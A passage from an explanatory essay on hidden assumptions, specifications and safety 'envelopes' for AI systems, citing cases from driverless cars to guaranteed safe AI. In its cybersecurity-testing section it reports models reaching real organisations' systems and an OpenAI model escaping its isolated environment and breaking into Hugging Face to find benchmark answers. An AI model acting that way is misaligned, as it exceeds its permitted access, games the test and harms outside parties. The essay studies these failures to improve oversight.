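Floridi worries about a larger version of this problem, in which people have to adapt to a world built for machines. Robbins gives the example of roads rebuilt for driverless cars. Pedestrians and cyclists would have to stay off them, and people who could not afford a new car would be left with crumbling older roads. Robbins replies that developers should work out the envelope a machine needs before releasing it, so that society can refuse the machine if it would do too much harm. This helps only if the people who would be harmed have a say in the decision.

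At the Danish agency, case workers label data, attend reviews and check outputs. They also propose most of the projects and can mute the models, which Asatiani and colleagues consider a gain in workplace democracy. Companies have less influence. About 160 rules apply to the reports they file, and some block a report until the company corrects it. The researchers did not interview anyone representing these companies, so the study cannot show whether the companies find the arrangement fair.

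### Reasons owed to the people affected

A person who is refused a loan may want to know why, and a list of the model's inputs and outputs does not explain the refusal. Robbins agrees, and would bar opaque algorithms from decisions that require reasons, such as those on loans and prison sentences. Envelopment in this sense limits which decisions a model may make but does not replace an explanation of those decisions.

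The Danish Business Authority keeps a person responsible for each decision. A team leader explained that if the agency dissolves a company and the company sues, the law requires the agency to present only the human's decision, though the agency wants to be able to explain the model's advice too. When a signature is missing, the human's reason fully explains the decision. Fraud cases are harder because a case worker may find good grounds for action after the model has flagged a company, but those grounds do not explain why the agency investigated that company and not a similar one.

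Explaining the algorithm would not always help either. The companion paper describes an Australian system that calculated welfare debts by a simple, explainable method but produced false debts because it combined two incompatible sources of data. Neither officials nor the people charged knew about the mismatch, and the government had removed the staff who might have caught the errors. Officials and the people charged therefore lacked two parts of an envelope, knowledge of the inputs and a human check on the outputs.

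Asatiani and colleagues still advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before they put limits around an opaque one. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that, among the many models with nearly equal accuracy, there is a good chance that one is simple enough for a person to follow. An interpretable fraud model would let the agency show a company the rule that flagged it.

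## What the cases share and where they differ

The Danish agency added its document filter only after a tester's picture of a toy animal had passed as a signed document. In the six cases discussed before aviation and the agency, the assumption behind a claim also came to light after the claim was made. Each of these assumptions could have been stated in one line of an envelope.

| Case | Claim | Assumption | Where it lay | Line of an envelope | When someone could check it |
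|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | The car stops for people on or within a metre of the crossing | Nobody further away steps out before the car arrives | Requirements | Distance from the crossing and walking speed that the claim covers | Before use, by filming crossings; during use, from recordings |
| Models with equal scores | A model that passes the held-out test is ready for use | Models with the same score behave alike | Training pipeline | Which trained copy the claim covers, and which stress tests it passed | Before use, by retraining and stress tests |
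| ACAS Xu | Each advisory satisfies a proved property | Acceptable advisories add up to a safe encounter | Formal property | Speeds, starting positions and duration of the encounters checked | Before use, by tracing whole encounters |
| Robustness proofs | No small change to the image alters the label | The deployed program matches exact arithmetic | Arithmetic | Number format, hardware and order of operations | Before use, if the set-up is fixed; during use, by comparing set-ups |
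| Coding benchmarks | The model solves a certain share of tasks | Another harness would give a similar score | Test software | Harness version, tools, retries and provider | Before use, by running a second harness |
| Medical chatbots | A model that passes the exam can advise patients | Patients describe their symptoms fully and act on the answer | Intended use | Who writes the prompt and who decides | Before use, in a study with the public; during use, from outcomes |

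All six assumptions failed. A person walking at an ordinary pace can start outside the one-metre margin and still reach the crossing before the car. Copies of one image classifier differed widely on pixelated photographs. The ACAS Xu networks steered aircraft into near collisions, and verifiers certified specially built digit classifiers that failed when the arithmetic changed. The ranking of three coding models depended on the harness, and people using chatbots named a relevant condition far less often than the chatbots did on their own.

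Checking took much more effort in some cases than in others. Bak and Tran's attempt to prove ACAS Xu safe failed within a minute, while the chatbot study needed 1,298 people. As the last column shows, someone could have checked every one of these assumptions before use. But researchers can report a failed assumption only if they have found a way to test it, so a list of known cases leaves out any that nobody can test.

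### Unthought of, unwritten or untrue

*Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues) sorts hidden assumptions by who is unaware of them. Some are so familiar that nobody writes them down, although anyone on the project could state them. Others are explicit in code or documents that customers never see, and some are unknown to developers, customers and users alike. A false assumption that is written down falls outside this scheme because it is not hidden, but it can do just as much damage.

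The key-value store that stored nothing is an example of an assumption nobody had thought of. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) gives another example, in which a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous while standing still.

An envelope can exclude conditions that nobody has thought of by listing only what it permits. A rule that a model may read only black-and-white documents excludes a toy animal even if nobody anticipated one as an input. This works only for properties that the envelope covers. The runway detector's envelope set no limit on image noise, so a very noisy picture could still fall within it.

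Specialists knew most of the assumptions in the table but had not written them down. Numerical analysts understood rounding long before anyone verified a neural network, and Katz and colleagues knew that their ACAS Xu properties did not cover whole encounters. The settings of a test harness are explicit in its code, but someone who reads only the score does not see them. An envelope helps most with assumptions like these, because writing one only requires recording what somebody already knows.

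That knowledge can disappear. Harel and colleagues point out that a requirement too obvious to write down at the start of a project may become obscure as people change roles. They also discuss the Patriot missile-defence system, which missed an incoming missile in 1991 because small timing errors had built up, and people died. They suggest the design may have assumed that operators would restart the system often. If the longest safe running time had been written down, the operators would have known when to restart it.

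Claude models were told in writing that they had no internet access during cybersecurity tests. This was false, and it made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. According to Krentsel and colleagues, models reached real organisations' systems in three of 141,006 reviewed runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three. Verifying the isolation before every test, as Anthropic's new rules require, is a much better check than sampling runs.

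Even checking an assumption beforehand may not be enough. In an OpenAI test in July 2026, the model exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to its isolated environment. It reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's answers. An ordinary connection test beforehand would probably have found no route to the internet, because the model opened the route itself. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor for each important assumption that software can observe, with a planned response to every alert.

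### Three tests of fuller specifications

In 2026, three research groups measured the effects of more detailed specifications. They studied research plans and program code, so their results are only indirect evidence about envelopes for trained models.

*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects descriptions of machine-learning methods that each fail to state one important detail clearly. The researchers took 163 real gaps from reproducibility reports and GitHub discussions, and created another 497 by altering complete descriptions. For 50 of the real gaps, they asked GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to write a full specification. Two judges, who did not know what information the model had received, found 14 per cent of the specifications ready to implement. When the model was also given the missing detail, they found 98 per cent ready.

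The large gain is hardly surprising, because the researchers supplied the detail that the judges were looking for. A smaller test on 20 artificial gaps is more informative because it included running code. Supplying the missing detail raised the share of programs that passed every test from 45 to 85 per cent, and the share that implemented the detail faithfully from 30 to 90 per cent. Without the detail, nine programs passed but only six were faithful, so at least three passed every test while implementing a method other than the intended one.

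In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) removed specification detail step by step. In each of 51 tasks, two coding agents wrote different parts of the same Python class (a bundle of data and the functions that use it). Neither agent could see the other's work or the code that set up the shared data. One had instructions to store data as lists, and the other as dictionaries, which file each item under a key. For comparison, a single agent with no such instructions saw the set-up code and wrote the whole class.

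| Specification | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Both scores fell with each cut, and the pair stayed about 30 points behind the single agent. In a follow-up, both agents in the pair saw the set-up code, but they still trailed by 15.7 points on average. Chacón Sartori concludes that working separately lowers the score independently of the conflicting instructions. But the agents still had those instructions in the follow-up, so it cannot show how much of the gap would remain without them.

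Another agent then tried to merge the two halves. With only function names and inputs, it passed 52.7 per cent of the tests, and adding a list of conflicts between the halves did not improve its score. With the full specification, it passed 88.9 per cent, about the same as the single agent. It may have ignored both halves and rewritten the class, so this result does not prove that it repaired them. The list's lack of benefit is more instructive, because knowing that two programs disagree does not show which is right. The same is true of models retrained with different seeds.

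In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had language models translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, with and without the relevant parts of an 18-document specification. With the specification, the share of code that loaded without error rose from 72.0 to 97.3 per cent, in a test of two models and 75 pieces of code. Agreement among three models on how to translate the code rose only from 83.1 to 83.8 per cent. The models already shared the industry's usual conventions, so most of the rules they followed described what they would have done anyway.

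The specification also did not make the data more accurate. In a separate test, 19 of 42 comparisons with a live Oracle database matched, both with the specification and without it. With the specification, cases of wrong data fell from 11 to 7, while cases of missing objects, such as tables, rose from 2 to 6. This may be a small improvement, since a missing table is easier to notice than a wrong number.

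One example in the specification led the models to write ten invalid declarations of a type of list they had been declaring correctly. Models followed one rule 23 per cent of the time when it appeared in a closing paragraph, 42 per cent when it appeared in the main decision table, and 34 per cent when it appeared in both. One of the two models accounted for nearly all of this effect. When Grynets and colleagues repeated identical runs, the measured effect of the specification on agreement typically varied by 14.4 points, so small differences may be due to chance.

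The first and third experiments had different results partly because the researchers chose their cases differently. Ma and colleagues used real gaps that had held up programmers, so no shared convention had supplied the answer. Grynets and colleagues looked at many decisions in a familiar kind of work. Writing an assumption down helps most where competent readers would otherwise guess differently. By this reasoning, an envelope for a medical model should be useful, because a hospital can't infer from convention which cameras took the training images.

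### Looking for what nobody has stated

In all three experiments, somebody already knew the missing information. When GPT-5.6-Sol had to find the real gaps itself and classify each one correctly, it scored 9.6 per cent, the best result among the 13 models that Ma and colleagues tested on research plans. When the researchers dropped the classification requirement on a sample of 50, it found 40 per cent, and people did substantially better. The model asked a good question in 80.6 per cent of cases when the gap was already identified, but in 13.6 per cent when it had to find the gap first. It also accepted 31 per cent of the incomplete descriptions as ready, so its approval of a specification is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

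Harel and colleagues suggest comparing a project's own documents with outside sources such as textbooks, regulations and reports of famous failures. Anything that appears in only one of them may point to a hidden assumption. Constants in a program also deserve attention, since using one implies that a single value suits every situation. If a description of road lanes omits their width, it may reflect an assumption that a car should drive the same way whatever the width. Human reviewers easily miss such assumptions because they tend to check what is in a diagram, and nothing reminds them of what is absent. Harel and colleagues tried some of these comparisons with ChatGPT in 2023, but only to show that automation was possible.

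Hollander, whose company sells testing tools for automated vehicles, argues that faults in a specification are obvious once someone finds them but impossible to list in advance. Hollander proposes combining many sources of risk in simulation, a few at a time. One accident that illustrates the need involved a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. Small combinations keep the search manageable, since ten factors with five settings each have about 9.8 million complete combinations but only 1,125 pairs of settings. The search can find unforeseen combinations, but somebody still has to think of the factors.

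Hollander also recommends testing at the edge of the operational design domain. If a car may not drive in snow, testers should find out what it does when snow begins to fall during a journey, because a domain that only excludes snow does not specify that behavior.

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want AI agents to look for cases where two reasonable readings of the requirements call for different actions, and to ask someone with authority to choose. An agent should also stop and ask when it meets a new kind of case, such as the first refund of $1,000 or more after thousands below $100. Adding reviewers helps less if they all read the same documents, because they may all miss what the documents leave out.

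### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that puts the assumptions into mathematical form and proves safety from them. It combines a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is A, the safety specification is a mathematical version of R, and the proof covers the whole argument that the system satisfies R, given A.

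Most of the proofs in the earlier cases covered less. A world model for ACAS Xu would have to include the aircraft's motion, so an attempted proof should reveal the near collisions, as Bak and Tran's attempt did.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the plans, as of May 2026, of a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One kind of specification would limit how much an AI system may increase the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a system π, a world model m and a permitted increase δ, this can be written

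P(harm | m, π) − P(harm | m, do nothing) ≤ δ

The programme is also meant to handle uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. One way is to require the inequality to hold for every model m in a set. The guarantee then holds if at least one model in the set describes the real situation accurately, even if nobody knows which.

The best argument for this approach is that it reduces how much people have to trust. An untrusted AI system can search for a very long proof and a small, trusted program can check it, so people can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. Ammann also allows for the world model being wrong, with a monitor that compares it with what happens and a back-up controller that can take over. HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems,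 including a helicopter with people on board.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn their world models as they act, build a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse, and correct their behaviour when it departs from the specification. This is a research agenda, although some parts already exist.

In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Ammann, a programme leader, described how ARIA's programme has moved from controlling physical systems to a broader toolkit that also covers software and hardware. Its first applications are now in cybersecurity, and physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on such safeguards had become less likely. The change also fits the view that proofs work best in bounded domains, since software is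 generally easier to model completely than a power grid, but this is not one of the reasons Ammann gives.

### Whether the assumptions can ever be complete

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirements match people's intentions or that the assumed environment matches the real one. To certify the requirements, someone would have to know what the people responsible would think of every relevant behaviour. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and people revise their wishes when they see a system at work. A program that predicts their judgements does not solve the problem, because it would be underspecified too. Many such programs could fit all past judgements and still disagree about new cases.

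The argument about the environment is logical. Deduction from a world model cannot establish whether the model omits something important about the world. Adding the missing condition produces a larger model, which may also omit something important. Real-world tests provide evidence, but they cannot cover every rare disaster or conditions that do not exist yet. A system can also change its own surroundings, as in Hollander's example of the bridge to Malmö, whose designers did not foresee how it would affect people's travel.

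John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described a related difficulty, the qualification problem, which is the problem of stating every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended result. For example, a coin in a zoo turnstile lets in one visitor unless the coin is fake, the barrier has rusted, or two people squeeze through together, and the list of exceptions has no natural end.

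McCarthy's response was a form of reasoning in which one assumes nothing unusual is happening and withdraws a conclusion when contrary evidence appears. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates a proof. Combining a proof with a runtime monitor works much like McCarthy's approach in practice. The proof remains valid, but operators stop relying on it when the monitor detects that an assumption has failed.

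None of this refutes guaranteed safe AI. Its proofs apply only relative to a world model, and the critics deny only that anyone can generally certify such a model as complete. Their argument does rule out inferring "safe" from "safe in the model". Krentsel and colleagues accept that certification is possible if both the intentions and the environment have fixed bounds, and they give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The requirement (x + y) mod 256 gives the right output for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A certificate for this requirement would still not cover the circuit's speed or heat tolerance.

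Proofs can also be useful outside fully bounded domains, because a world model does not have to list every cause if it limits their combined effect. Suppose engineers want to prove that a car travelling at 15 metres per second stops within 30 metres once its brakes engage. If it slows evenly, the deceleration must be at least

15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 metres per second per second

The proof holds whether rain, oil or worn tyres reduce the grip, as long as the car achieves that deceleration. This assumption replaces an open-ended list of conditions with one inequality that engineers can test on real roads. But they cannot certify that the inequality will always hold, and a car that detects ice only when it brakes may detect it too late.

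The same approach is much harder to apply to a medical chatbot. Nobody has a short set of measurements that covers everything a worried patient might leave out, or every outcome people would consider bad. How widely guaranteed safe AI can be used therefore depends largely on how many useful tasks allow such simple limits. Ammann recognises part of this difficulty, and the programme includes research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

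Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that verification would have limits even with a perfect specification. According to the paper, no fast method can always reject bad systems and always accept good ones over unlimited inputs. Part of the argument relies on the known worst-case difficulty of verifying neural networks. The rest assumes that a fast method examines only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it did not examine.

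This is true of testing, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier outputs 1 for any input above a threshold θ and is acceptable if θ is at most 0.05. Anyone who can read θ can check this with one comparison. A safety programme can also use a verifier that sometimes rejects good systems, as long as it never accepts a bad one.

### Envelopes as specifications

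An envelope is also a specification, so it has the same problem. It states that a claim holds within certain limits, which assumes that no unlisted condition matters, however long the list is. A monitor adds further assumptions. The runway monitor, for example, depends on working satellite navigation.

This regress has no logical end, but people can stop it at limits that are easy to check, such as the aircraft's distance from the runway. Incident reports can provide evidence, but never proof, about whether an unlisted condition matters. Another condition is worth listing if someone can check it and the result could change a decision.

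A written assumption can also give false reassurance if readers mistake it for one that has been checked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation can be valid and still mislead people about the system. The survey also describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

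Grynets and colleagues, for example, counted one revision of their specification as a success because the models disagreed less often. They later found that agreement had risen because both models were following the rule in question less often. Compliance had fallen from 57 to 50 per cent for one model and from 20 to 3 per cent for the other.

Krentsel and colleagues want an assurance case to name the people responsible for each claim and the conditions that would invalidate it. For the cybersecurity tests, the entry for "no internet access" could have included the result of a connection test, the name of the person who ran it and an instruction to stop if any outside address responded.
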